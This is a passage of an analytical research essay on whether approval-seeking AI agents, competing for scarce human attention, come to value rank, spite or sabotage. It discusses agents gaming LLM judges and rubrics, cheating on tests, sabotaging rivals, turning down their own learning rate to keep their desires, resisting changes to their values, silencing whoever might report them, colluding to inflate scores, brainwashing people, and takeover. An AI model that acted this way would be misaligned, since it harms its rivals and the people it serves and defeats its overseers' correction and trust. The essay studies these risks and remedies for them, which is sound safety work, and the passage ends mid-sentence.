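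Suppose two agents answer questions from users. Each user marks an answer as helpful or unhelpful without seeing the other agent's answer, and an agent's reward is the number of helpful marks it gets. Each agent can answer up to 10 questions a day. An agent can also lock its rival out for the day, but it can then answer only nine questions itself. For simplicity, assume that users mark every answer as helpful.

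The experimenters would run three versions. In the first, users ask 10 questions a day. The agents normally split these evenly, but one that locks out its rival gets all 10. In the second, users also ask 10, but the experimenters withdraw the 5 that would have gone to the locked-out agent, so the spillover share is zero. In the third, users ask 30, which is more than both agents together can answer. Some pairs would have the absolute reward and others a relative one, equal to an agent's own marks minus its rival's.

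| Version | Marks without a lockout | Marks after locking the rival out | Change in absolute reward | Change in relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce, and the rival's questions pass to the agent | 5 | 9 | +4 | +9 |
| Scarce, and the rival's questions disappear | 5 | 4 | −1 | +4 |
| Plentiful | 10 | 9 | −1 | +9 |

If agents with an absolute reward compete only as a means to approval, they should learn to lock out their rivals in the first version but not in the other two. Agents with a relative reward should learn to do it in all three. The second version matters most because locking out rivals there lowers an agent's approval. If agents with an absolute reward still did it, the pursuit of approval would not fully explain why they compete. If they never learned to do it even in the first version, the worry about absolute rewards would look exaggerated.

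That last conclusion follows only if the agents can learn to use the lock. Small networks in Gathering attacked less because they aimed badly, which an experimenter could easily mistake for good nature. The relative-reward agents guard against this mistake, because if they learn to use the lock and the absolute-reward agents don't, the difference must come from the reward. A dummy lock that uses up a question and does nothing would show how often agents lock out a rival by trying things at random.

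Two agents that can lock each other out may do it in self-defence, so the experiment needs a separate check for fear. In some runs, only one agent should have the lock, so that it has nothing to fear from the other. Each agent would also need its own network and its own reward, or the experiment would have the same problem as Survivor.

The users could be simulated at first, as in El and Zou's study, but people should replace them before anyone relies on the result. Unlike simulated users, people get tired and bored, and they might think less of an assistant if they learned that it had locked out a colleague. Spoiling would then lose the assistant more approval. The experimenters could measure this effect by telling only some users about the lockouts.

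Even a well-run version would use an ordinary reward, delivered when a user clicks a button, so it would leave out the imagined approval in Byrnes's account. A negative result from small learners would also be only mildly reassuring because, unlike an agent that plans, they would have to find the lock by chance.

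## Can competition that began as a means come to be wanted for itself?

Suppose the editor's employer lightens her workload, so that each assistant can have as much of her time as it can use. An assistant that competed only for her time no longer has a reason to compete. But if it has come to value being ahead for its own sake, it will keep competing. Whether designers can stop the competition by ending a shortage therefore depends on what the agents learned to value during it.

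### How a value function can keep a rivalry going

When approval is scarce, reward often follows being ahead of a rival, so the critic may learn to rate being ahead highly, just as the household robot's critic learned to rate a clear table highly.

A simple learning rule shows how long this can last. After each episode, the critic moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward the agent actually received:

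new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

For example, an agent might get 10 units of approval during a shortage when it leads its rival and 0 when it trails. After enough episodes, the critic assigns a value of 10 to leading and 0 to trailing. When the shortage ends, the agent gets 10 either way. Each time it trails after that, the value of trailing moves a tenth of the remaining distance to 10, rising first to 1 and then to 1.9. After 20 times, the gap between leading and trailing has shrunk to 10 × 0.9²⁰, or about 1.2.

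But an agent that expects no reward when it trails will try not to fall behind. If it falls behind once in 50 episodes, it needs 1,000 episodes to get those 20 lessons. If it never falls behind, the gap stays at 10.

Byrnes expects a desire to go away soon once it no longer predicts reward. In this example, though, leading still predicts a reward of 10. The low value the agent assigns to trailing is out of date, and if the agent learns only from its own rewards, it has to trail to correct that value.

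Agents may also learn to compete much faster than they learn to stop. Suppose leading is worth 9 after subtracting 1 for effort, whether or not there is a shortage of approval. When approval is plentiful, trailing is worth 10, so the agent doesn't bother to lead. When a shortage begins, the agent trails twice and gets no approval. Its estimate of the value of trailing falls to 9 and then to 8.1, so it now prefers to lead. If the shortage lasts until that estimate reaches zero, the agent will have to trail 22 times after the shortage ends before it prefers trailing again. If it trails only once every 50 episodes, that takes 1,100 episodes.

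It is debatable whether this agent wants rank for its own sake. Its critic's forecast is wrong, and enough experience would correct it. Until then, the agent behaves much as if it wanted rank for its own sake.

### When experience doesn't correct a fear

In avoidance learning, a person or animal learns to stay away from something that hurt. The avoidance can last for the same reason as the agent's rivalry, since someone who always stays away never finds out that the danger has passed. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, cites an experiment by C. E. Smith in which a conditioned fear was harder to remove after a day's delay. He thinks this supports the advice to drive again immediately after an accident.

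Sometimes a fear persists even after contact with the feared thing. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) discusses such cases, which Scott Alexander calls trapped priors. If the very idea of a spider causes strong arousal, then meeting a harmless garden spider is frightening too, and the fright seems to confirm the fear. Byrnes says that such a fear may survive thousands of encounters and that removing it may take carefully designed exposure therapy.

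The same could happen with trailing. If half of what the agent feels when it trails comes from the approval it receives and half from what it expected to feel, it learns at half the speed, and after trailing 20 times the gap is 3.6 instead of 1.2. The gap is 8.2 if nine tenths of the feeling comes from expectation, and it never shrinks if all of it does.

These proportions are invented. An ordinary reinforcement learner wouldn't have this problem because its reward doesn't depend on what it expects. An AGI with Approval Reward might have it, since its reward would depend on its own thoughts.

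### Motives that outlive their origin

The personality psychologist Allport thought that the same kind of persistence was common in motives other than fear. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, and he called this functional autonomy. A sailor who went to sea to earn a living may become a wealthy banker and still long for the sea. A miser keeps hoarding after he has escaped poverty. A businessman who has been financially secure for years works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, to carry on with his plans.

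These cases have other possible explanations. The banker may miss his shipmates, and the businessman may still enjoy being admired. Allport also mentions workmen who can't bring themselves to do a slipshod job, even when nobody's praise depends on it. Byrnes would probably say that such a workman still gets a little Approval Reward by imagining what people would think of the job.

An AGI with Approval Reward might likewise get some reward from imagining that people admire it for winning, long after winning has stopped bringing it more of the editor's time. The value its critic assigns to winning would then be accurate, so more experience wouldn't make the AGI stop wanting to win.

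Allport's experimental evidence is mixed. Rats that had learned a long route to a goal kept using it after learning a shorter one, but only for a time. Industrial researchers found that workers kept up a faster pace after firms withdrew the special incentives for it. But Allport accepts that a dog soon stops salivating at a bell if food never follows it.

Allport offered an explanation for why some of these habits last and others fade in his reply to William McDougall, a psychologist who traced all motives to instincts. McDougall had asked why, if means turn into motives, people who have mastered walking don't feel an ever stronger urge to walk. Allport replied that a skill motivates people only while they are still mastering it. A child learning to walk does it for its own sake, but once walking is automatic, it is only a way to get somewhere. Art, science and love keep motivating people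 because nobody ever perfects them.

If he is right, competition for rank is likely to come to be wanted for itself, because rivals keep improving and no lead is permanently safe. An agent whose lead was safe might lose interest. But this is an old conjecture about people, and the learning rule above doesn't distinguish finished skills from unfinished ones.

The same process can also make people better. Allport thinks it explains how children who start out selfish become considerate. Byrnes's hope for pride depends on a similar change, where an agent that is honest because people approve comes to value honesty even when nobody is looking. Designers who rely on this change can't assume that an agent won't also come to value winning for its own sake.

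### When a rival becomes an enemy

An agent with human-like drives could also come to want a rival's defeat because it sees the rival as an enemy. Byrnes suggests that people who directly make our lives worse move towards "enemy" on his friend-or-enemy parameter, much as in his account of envy. In another of his examples, Alice wants pizza for dinner, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents have to pick one. Beth's arguments for sushi raise the chance that Alice will have a worse evening, so Alice begins to treat her as an enemy and may want to punish her. Byrnes says he hasn't worked through the mechanism in detail.

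The sisters are competing for something scarce, since the family will have only one kind of dinner. It is a small inference that an assistant competing for the editor's hours would come to see its rival the same way. Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward would then switch on, and the rival's losses would be rewarding in themselves.

Even a little Schadenfreude Reward could change what the agent does. In the earlier example, the agent could give up 1 unit of approval to make its rival lose 20. An absolute agent would do this only if the spillover share were above 0.05. If the agent also gets 0.06 units of reward for each unit the rival loses, spoiling earns it 1.2 units, more than the 1 it gives up, even if none of the rival's lost approval passes to it.

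More experience wouldn't correct this, because the agent really is getting a reward. Once the shortage ended, the rival might drift back towards "friend", but Byrnes doesn't say how quickly.

The change may also be sudden. Byrnes guesses that the brain cells for "friend" and those for "enemy" inhibit each other, as he thinks those for hunger and fullness do. A person can feel more or less friendly towards someone, but crossing from friend to enemy would bring on different kinds of behaviour.

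Byrnes's proposal to hold the parameter at "friend" would prevent this, but he suspects that programmers might have to allow a little spite during training. That would be risky, because the critic learns many of its values then. If the agents were also competing for scarce approval, the critic might keep rating a rival's failures highly for some time after the programmers switched spite off.

An agent with no spite could have a reason to attack a rival even without scarcity. Byrnes imagines that Carol admires Doris, who likes honesty. If Carol gets angry at Ella for being dishonest, Doris will infer that Carol cares about honesty too, and Carol enjoys the approval she expects. Byrnes adds that Carol might act this way without feeling much anger. Similarly, an assistant could denounce a rival to impress the editor, even if the editor had plenty of time for both of them.

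### Why a capable agent might stop

So far, the agent could learn that the shortage was over only by falling behind and seeing what happened, but a brain-like AGI could just be told.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes distinguishes updates to the world model from updates to desires. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda has learned a fact but still wants the same things. Since decisions depend on both facts and desires, a new fact can immediately change what an agent does.

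Suppose the editor tells the agent that spends 1 unit of effort to lead that she now has plenty of time. If the agent follows each plan through to the approval it would receive, it finds that leading is worth 9 and trailing is worth 10, so it can stop competing that day. But if it plans only as far as being ahead or behind, and relies on the critic to judge how good that is, it still values leading at 9 and trailing at 0.

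Whether an old rivalry lasts therefore depends largely on how far ahead the agent plans. Byrnes compares habits to stored results of planning, and notes that learning habits requires updating desires, while planning doesn't. The more an agent relies on habit, the longer the rivalry is likely to last.

Planning can also help an agent protect a rivalry. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted, which he calls "deliberate incomplete exploration". An agent that valued being ahead for its own sake might foresee that a period of trailing would teach it to stop caring about being ahead, and so avoid trailing. It might even hack into its own code and turn down the learning rate. Byrnes thinks we should expect AGIs to resist changes to their desires by default, but he doesn't think this is inevitable, since people are often happy to see their desires change as they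 age.

Programmers could preserve a rivalry by accident if they paused the updates to an agent's desires. They might do this because further learning tends to make the agent better at exploiting flaws in its reward function. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents the choice as a dilemma. If the updates continue, the agent eventually reaches situations where the reward function no longer matches what its designers intended, but if they stop, the agent's old values gradually lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes. Byrnes leans towards letting the updates continue. That would also help with an outdated rivalry, whereas a pause at the end of a shortage would preserve whatever the agent had learned during it.

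Continued learning doesn't help, though, if the reward function rewards winning for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) explains how this can happen when an AI system learns a reward function from people's choices. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health can look like someone who prefers the taste of vegetables. Similarly, if people choose whichever assistant is ahead because they expect better help from it, a reward model may learn to reward being ahead for its own sake.

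A small error of this kind can have a large effect. In a simple case modelled on Marklund and colleagues' example, an agent gets a reward of 20 for reaching the true goal, then has to wait about 100 steps for another chance. On the way it must pass through an intermediate stage where the true reward is −1 per step. If the learned reward function mistakenly gives +1 per step for this stage, the agent gets 1 per step by staying there and only about 0.2 per step by continuing to the goal. It therefore stays, which is the worst thing it could do by the true reward. More training on the same reward function would only make this behaviour more reliable. Marklund and colleagues prove their result for a world with three states and expect the problem to arise in more complex ones, but they leave a general theorem for future work.

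### Means that trained agents kept pursuing

An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) resembles the end of a shortage. An agent collected keys to open chests and received a reward for each chest it opened. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys shown in its inventory display.

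The agent still sought keys after the scarcity that had made them valuable was gone. But the test measured only what the agent had already learned, so it doesn't show whether more training would have stopped this. There were also no other agents competing for the keys. A closer test would train agents in Gathering while apples were scarce, then make apples plentiful, continue the training and measure how long the agents kept shooting each other.

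*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a language model in OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned to cheat on the tests for its programming tasks. As training continued, it also became more deceptive on a separate measure involving tools, while a baseline model became less so. This suggests that what a model learns to do for a reward can affect its behaviour elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the behaviour would last once the reward changed.

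*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically when an agent with the wrong goal can get through training. In the paper's example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. A mouse that wants to reach the corner does nearly as well as one that wants the cheese. Here, approval corresponds to the cheese, and being ahead corresponds to the corner. If approval is scarce in almost every training episode, an agent that wants rank behaves almost identically to one that wants approval.

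Suppose each episode is scored from 0 to 1. Let α be the fraction of training episodes in which pursuing the wrong goal can lower the agent's score, and let ε be the largest gap allowed between the agent's average score and the best possible average when training stops. If α is no greater than ε, an agent that pursues the wrong goal can still meet this standard. For example, if approval is plentiful in 1% of training episodes and ε is 0.02, an agent that wants rank can meet it even if it scores zero in every plentiful episode. If approval is nearly always plentiful after training, the agent may keep competing. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is.

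Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose having an adversary choose the training episodes. It picks situations with high regret, where the agent scores far below the best score it could have achieved. If an agent wastes approval by competing when there is plenty, the adversary will keep giving it plentiful episodes until it stops. In theory, an agent that comes within ε of the best result in this kind of training can't fall more than ε short on average in any mix of the situations the adversary can choose from. In their grid-world experiments, current versions of the method made agents less likely to pursue the wrong goal but didn't always prevent it. Designers also need to be able to create the plentiful episodes and reward the agent correctly in them.

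But regret measures only the agent's own loss. If spoiling lowers the agent's approval by 0.01 and training allows a shortfall of 0.02, the agent can pass while spoiling in every episode, even if its rival loses nearly all its approval. The method could therefore remove a rivalry that greatly reduces the agent's own approval but leave one that barely reduces it.

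## Can designers remove the scarcity?

If two assistants are competing for one editor's time, their employer could hire a second editor. In the contest model, this makes them compete harder, because each agent's effort rises in proportion to the approval available. Doubling the supply from 100 units to 200 doubles each assistant's effort from 25 to 50. They end up with more approval, but they still put effort worth half the total into competing.

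A finite supply of approval can be enough even for agents whose reward always rises with more of it, because each agent can collect only a limited amount. In Gathering, reward rose with every apple, yet no agents learned to attack when apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them. But hiring more editors would probably help only for a while, because an AI that writes a draft in seconds, and that its owner can copy, could keep a great many of them busy.

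### Letting software do the grading

An automated grader, such as the reward model described earlier, predicts how a person would judge a piece of work. With enough computing power, it can grade thirty thousand agents as well as it grades two.

Many developers now use a language model as the judge and give it a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual formula for the reward:

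*R* = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

where *s*₁ is the judge's score on the first criterion and *w*₁ is that criterion's weight. If accuracy has a weight of 3 and clarity a weight of 1, an accurate but muddled draft gets 3/4. The formula doesn't mention any other agent, so this is an absolute reward.

People still have to decide what the rubric should reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The physicians had to write the rubrics only once, however many models the test grades, so grading one model doesn't use up effort needed to grade another.

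However, models learn to get high scores without doing the work. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model whose answers increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation that the question asked for. The researchers searched for such claims and had a language model regrade the answers containing them, with instructions not to reward a claim by itself. The average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. These answers were the most likely to have inflated scores, and the regrader was also a language model, so the drop doesn't show that half of all marks were undeserved. The original scores also became less useful for training, because by a late stage all eight answers to a question got full marks in 41% of cases, and the scores then didn't distinguish between them.

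Mathematics offers a cleaner test because the right answers are known. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a model on school-level maths problems but replaced the usual answer check with a small language-model judge. The judge's scores rose sharply, while accuracy on test problems peaked early. Gradient regularization, which steers training away from places where small changes in the model sharply change the reward, reduced the problem. A weaker judge with gradient regularization did as well as a stronger judge without it. The researchers warn, though, that their method could itself cause gaming with some reward functions.

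*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in a judge's scores averages out over many answers, but bias persists, and a model can learn what the judge wrongly favours, such as long answers, flattery or claims to be correct. Gaming occurs when training keeps raising the part of the score that comes from bias while true quality stays flat or falls.

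An agent that fools the grader doesn't lower any other agent's score, so gaming the grader doesn't bring back rivalry. Even a badly gamed grader would be good enough if designers only wanted to stop agents competing for rank. But they also wanted approval to make the agents honest and helpful, and a gamed grader rewards agents for seeming so.

### How much human checking a grader needs

To catch gaming, people have to check the grader. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a method in which people label a small sample of answers and use it to estimate how often the grader passes good answers and how often it passes bad ones. Suppose it passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If 60% of an agent's answers are good, the grader passes 62% of them (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4), and anyone who knows those two rates can work back from 62% to 60%.

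Now suppose the agent learns to claim that its bad answers are correct, and the judge starts passing 60% of them. The agent's work is no better, but the judge now passes 78% of it, and the old correction gives an estimate that 83% of the answers are good. So people have to keep labelling new samples as long as the agent keeps learning.

This is still far less work than judging everything. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that using a fixed number of human labels to correct a judge sometimes gives a more precise estimate than using those labels alone, depending on the judge's error rates and the quality of the answers. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing systems instead treat the judge's output as the truth or adjust it by rules of thumb.

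For some judgements, people who can check the grader are scarce. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that expert ratings remain the standard in fields such as safety assessment and mental health, where a rating partly expresses a view of what is right. *EuroExec* (2026), which tested models on decisions that European executives face, found that human evaluation was the best method for open-ended tasks. It also notes that extending the test to newer models gets harder as the organisation loses access to the experts who took part.

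Researchers have tried to rely on fewer human checks. *Rubric Dropout* regrades a model's answers every 20 training steps with a stronger judge from a different family of models. If the two judges' scores diverge, the model is probably learning to exploit the weaker one. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), the remedy in *Rubric Dropout* is to drop some criteria at random at every step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* aims to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. These methods make a grader harder to game, but the stronger judge is also a model and has its own biases.

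Byrnes has a different reason for keeping people involved. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he suggests that an AGI should get approval in conversation with live humans because it is supposed to share its insights with them. He also thinks that wanting real people's approval has good effects, such as respect for democratic fairness, along with bad ones, such as sycophancy. If an AGI cared only about a grader's marks, approval would not be scarce, but the AGI would also lose much of the benefit that Approval Reward was meant to provide.

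### Reviewing work at random

Designers could keep human reviewers and stop agents from influencing which acts get reviewed. Suppose reviewers have time to review 1 act in 100. Software picks acts at random after the agents have finished them, and multiplies each reviewer's score by 100 to set the reward. An act that a reviewer would score at 0.8 then earns 80 if it is picked and 0 if it isn't. Its expected reward is 0.01 × 80 = 0.8, the same as if people reviewed every act.

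This lets the quality of an agent's work affect its reward, unlike dividing the editor's week by coin toss. But an agent can't get more reviews by seeking the reviewer's favor or hurting a rival's chances.

The weighting matters as much as the random draw. Suppose two agents submit 500 acts each and people can review 10. If each review counted once, each agent could expect 5 reviews. An agent that tripled its output to 1,500 acts could expect 7.5, leaving its rival with 2.5. The extra acts lower each act's chance of review from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, but with weighting, each review counts 200 times instead of 100. If every act is worth 0.8, the rival still expects a total of 400, so the busier agent no longer gains at its rival's expense. The busier agent's own expected total still rises from 400 to 1,200, so designers might prefer to reward the average act instead of the sum.

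The cost is noise. The standard deviation of the reward for an act worth 0.8 is

0.8 × √(0.99/0.01) ≈ 8

or ten times the reward itself. To estimate the average reward with a standard error of 0.1, a learner would need about 6,300 acts, of which people would review about 63. If a rival's extra output halves the chance of a review, the standard deviation rises to about 11. The rival can't reduce the agent's expected reward, but it can slow the agent's learning.

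More careful reviews make this worse. For work that is hard to evaluate, Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, suggests audits that investigate selected parts in great depth. If reviewers spent thirty times as long on each act, they could cover only 1 in 3,000, and the standard deviation would be about 44.

An automated grader can remove much of the noise. Let *g* be the grader's score and *h* the human reviewer's. An unreviewed act earns *g*, and a reviewed act earns *g* + 100 × (*h* − *g*), so the human score also corrects for the grader's mistakes on unreviewed acts.

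| Act | Reward without a review | Reward with a review | Expected reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 0.8, no grader | 0 | 80 | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| Worth 0.8, grader gives 0.9 | 0.9 | −9.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Worth 0.2, grader gives 1.0 | 1.0 | −79 | 0.2 | 8.0 |

In the last row, the agent has fooled the grader completely, but on average it gains nothing. Statisticians use the same method to combine a few reliable labels with many unreliable ones. It seems to be the best remedy for scarce reviewers, because the grader can provide most of the ratings while people correct its errors.

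This method relies on rare, very large penalties. If programmers clipped extreme rewards to make training steadier, they would remove most of the correction, and the agent could again gain reward by fooling the grader. The agent also mustn't be able to tell which acts people will review, or it could do good work only on those.

People also pay attention outside formal reviews, which is a bigger limitation. In Byrnes's account, a smile across a room can be rewarding, and no random draw decides who gets it. Programmers would have to switch Approval Reward off outside the sessions the software picked, which would remove most of the everyday contact he hopes will teach an AGI good manners. Random review also wouldn't settle who gets a scarce job, because the editor wants the best fact-checker and won't choose one by lottery.

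### Capping the reward

Instead of changing how people give approval, designers could limit how much of it each agent wants. Suppose there are 100 units of approval a day and four agents. If each agent's reward stops rising at 20 units, together they want 80, and there is enough for all of them. If it stops at 30, they want 120, and they have something to compete for. In general, the supply is sufficient only if

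*n* × cap ≤ *B*

At a cap of 20, a fifth agent uses up the last of the supply and a sixth restores the competition.

Even then, each agent has to receive enough approval. If the editor gives 70 units to her favourite assistant and 10 to each of the other three, those three have a reason to compete, although the total is more than enough for all four. The favourite has no reason to resist them, since it could lose 50 units without losing any reward.

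Agents may also need a safety margin. Suppose each agent's approval varies by 5 units from day to day, up or down with equal odds. An agent that averages 20 gets 15 on its bad days, and the cap limits its reward to 20 on its good days, so its reward averages 17.5. To get the full 20 every day, it needs to average 25. Five such agents need 125 units in total, even though their caps add up to only 100.

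Developers can copy an AI far more easily than they can find more reviewers, so a cap that is low enough today may soon be too high. They could set the cap at *B*/*n* so that it falls automatically as agents are added, but then the existing agents would have a reason to keep newcomers out. For example, adding a fifth agent to a group of four would lower the cap from 25 to 20, and each of the original four would lose 5 units of reward. They would lose nothing from the addition if the cap had been fixed at 20 from the start.

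A cap also weakens the incentive to behave well. An agent that reaches a cap of 20 by noon earns nothing more for good work that afternoon, and if it has 30, it can lose 10 units by annoying people without reducing its reward. Designers could fix the second problem by capping approval but counting disapproval in full. The agent could then always lose reward by behaving badly, but it would also have a reason to silence anyone who might report it.

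### Why diminishing returns aren't enough

A gentler version would let each unit of approval bring a little less reward than the one before. Forethought proposes something similar for money and computing power. It recommends training AIs to value wealth of *w* dollars roughly as

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*)

Utility rises quickly at first and then approaches 1 without reaching it. An AI with this utility function would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of owning the universe, so people could pay it a small wage not to attempt a takeover.

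The curve keeps rising, but more and more slowly. If it measures approval instead of dollars, going from 50 units to 60 adds 0.058 to the agent's reward, while going from 500 to 510 adds only 0.0006. Because that gain is still positive, the agent would take those 10 units from a rival if doing so had no downside. Forethought accepts that its AIs would still prefer more resources to fewer.

When agents do lose approval by competing, diminishing returns make no difference in the contest model. If an agent's reward always rises with net approval, however slowly, the effort that gives it the most net approval also gives it the most reward.

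Diminishing returns do help if effort carries a separate, constant penalty. Suppose the reward function has the shape above but also deducts 0.001 for each unit of effort, and a unit of effort wins one unit of approval. The agent will stop at about 230 units, because each further unit adds less than 0.001. The combination works much like a cap. But programmers would have to include that penalty deliberately, and Forethought doesn't want one. It argues that diminishing utility describes only which gambles an AI prefers and needn't make it work less hard as it gets richer, and it hopes to train AIs to work equally hard whether they have $10 or $1,000. That would keep them useful, but an agent trained this way to seek approval would compete just as hard when it already had plenty.

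The curve does change the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose an agent could sabotage a rival with a 90% chance of gaining 20 units of approval and a 10% chance of getting caught and losing 100. On average it would gain 8 units, so an agent whose reward rose in a straight line would do it. An agent with the curve above would refuse, however much approval it already had. But it would still commit sabotage that was certain to succeed, and making it more risk-averse could make petty sabotage more attractive. Forethought warns that an overly risk-averse AI would steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of cooperating for a 51% chance of $394. Similarly, an assistant that never risked starting a rumour about a colleague might still often withhold a useful source.

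A cap or a curve applies only to the reward that programmers write, and the agent may learn to want other things. Forethought raises this problem in explaining why developers should pay AIs in real resources rather than in points. An AI that had all the points it wanted might also care about paperclips, and its appetite for those could be unlimited. Similarly, an agent with a cap on approval might have learned to value being ahead or having a large audience, and the reward function would not limit how much of either it wanted. The objection about unlimited appetite therefore still applies under a cap, but it is weaker because it depends on what the agent happens to learn.

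### Having fewer rivals

The single superintelligence that Byrnes mostly has in mind would have no AI rivals, but a developer who chooses to run only one AGI can't stop others from running their own. In the *Notes*, he assumes that if one group can build brain-like AGI, many others will probably do so within a year or two, and quite possibly within months.

An AGI rewarded for absolute approval might try to stop anyone from building a second AGI if the second would take half its audience. A world with a single AGI might therefore be a result of rank competition rather than a way to avoid it.

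AGIs needn't be rivals if they want approval from different people. Byrnes thinks programmers could choose whose approval an AGI cares about, with software that recognises those people on video. A developer could assign each AGI its own person, so that no AGI would gain by winning the approval of another's person. That would require as many people as AGIs, and each AGI would learn to please one person, partly by appealing to that person's vanity and prejudices.

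Copies of one model might not be rivals either. Forethought considers two extremes. With "equal caring", a copy is indifferent between receiving $5 itself and another copy receiving it. With "zero caring", it places no value on what other copies get. A thousand copies of an approval-seeking AGI would be rivals only with zero caring. Designers could encourage equal caring by, for example, giving the copies a shared reward. But agents that have nothing to gain from exposing one another may cooperate to inflate all their scores.

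A lone AGI could still compete with people for the editor's time. She has perhaps 110 waking hours a week, and any hour she spends with the AGI is one her family, friends and colleagues don't get. Sympathy Reward gives the AGI a reason to leave her friendships alone if losing them would make her unhappy. But if she found the AGI better company than her friends, both of its rewards would favour taking up more of her time.

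An agent might not have to accept the limits of human attention. Byrnes's admiration-seeking superintelligence brainwashes people, then alters their brains so that they can feel "astronomical" levels of adulation. It has no rivals, and it deals with the shortage of adulation by increasing the supply. A cap would remove its reason to seek more than the set amount, but it might still alter people's brains to make sure it gets that much.

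## Can an agent be rewarded for approval that others do not lose?

An employer can choose what to reward the editor's assistants for, even though it can't make her week longer. If the reward depends on something two assistants can both have, such as a mark of 80 out of 100, neither has to take it from the other.

### Marking against a fixed standard

The most familiar way to reward an agent without taking approval from others is to mark each draft against a criterion, as a driving examiner does, so that everyone can pass. Choosing the better of two drafts instead creates a fixed number of wins for agents to compete for.

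It works only if the standard stays put. A rubric doesn't move unless somebody rewrites it, but an editor who has just read nine excellent drafts may be harder on an ordinary tenth than she would have been last month. Suppose that

mark = quality − λ × (rise in the other assistants' average quality)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 for how far her standard follows the others' work. If λ is 0, the standard is fixed. If λ is 1, she is marking on a curve, and the assistants in effect have a relative reward.

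Even a small λ can reward an assistant for spoiling a rival's work. Suppose an assistant can give up 1 mark to make its only rival's draft 20 marks worse. The lower standard adds 20λ to the assistant's own mark, so it gains overall when λ is above 0.05. The spillover share had the same threshold, because a drifting standard is one way for a rival's loss to become the agent's gain. With ten rivals, spoiling one draft lowers the average by only 2 marks, so λ would have to exceed 0.5.

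How far human judges drift is an empirical question, and the employer could measure it cheaply by slipping an old draft back into the editor's pile. If the draft earned 70 in January and 64 in June, and the other assistants' work improved by 20 marks in between, λ is about 0.3. The employer could then add the missing marks back before setting the reward. (This assumes she doesn't recognise the draft.)

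The editor might also raise the standard on purpose, because once all ten assistants pass, she can no longer use their marks to decide which to rely on. An assistant that foresees this would rather its colleagues didn't do too well. Similarly, factory workers on piece rates sometimes pressed fast colleagues to slow down because they expected the firm to cut the rate.

A fixed standard governs only the marks the editor gives. In Byrnes's account, her attention is also part of what makes her approval rewarding, and that attention is still limited.

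### Approval of single acts

Many moves against a rival benefit an agent later. For example, an assistant might withhold a source today so that the editor will rely on the assistant next month. An agent that chose each act by how much the editor would approve of that act by itself would have no reason to make such a move.

*Approval directed agents* (Christiano, 2014) proposed an agent that estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action if she considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The agent predicts most ratings instead of asking her for them, so one overseer can supervise many agents. One agent can therefore gain predicted approval without reducing what others can gain, at least once it can predict her ratings well.

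Suppose the editor would rate sharing a source at 0.9 and withholding it at 0.2, but withholding would bring the assistant 5 extra units of approval next month. An agent that adds up present and future approval compares 0.9 with 5.2 and withholds the source. Christiano's agent compares only the immediate ratings, 0.9 and 0.2, so it shares the source.

Christiano's agent makes a decision only if it looks good to both the agent and its overseer, so it is only as good as the weaker of the two. In chess, it would play the moves the overseer thinks are good, even if it knew better ones. But Christiano expects it to fail gently. If an apathetic overseer judged actions only superficially, the agent would behave half-heartedly rather than scheme against her.

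Christiano was less sure that anyone could build an intelligent agent of this kind without it developing internal goals, because predicting someone's ratings may itself take planning. Such goals could bring back some rivalry. An assistant whose internal goal is to predict the editor accurately would benefit from asking her questions, so it might compete for her time. Christiano proposes that the agent choose its internal steps by her approval as well, so that it asks questions only if she would want it to spend her time on them.

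Byrnes returned to the idea in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), starting from an argument by Abram Demski, another safety researcher. An agent that maximises the verdict a person will give later can improve that verdict by deceiving or brainwashing her. If she judges the plan now instead, "brainwash her" scores badly and the agent drops it. A plan to make the editor depend on one assistant and forget the others should fail in the same way, provided she would dislike it today.

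A person going about her day considers several plans a second, so nobody could check an AGI's plans by hand, and the AGI would need a learned substitute for the human judge. That substitute may be wrong. It is also limited to what the person understands, so it can't assess a plan to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", an example Byrnes invented. Christiano worked for years on methods to overcome both problems, but Byrnes thinks none of them would work very well.

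### Agents that don't plan for later approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the first action to maximise

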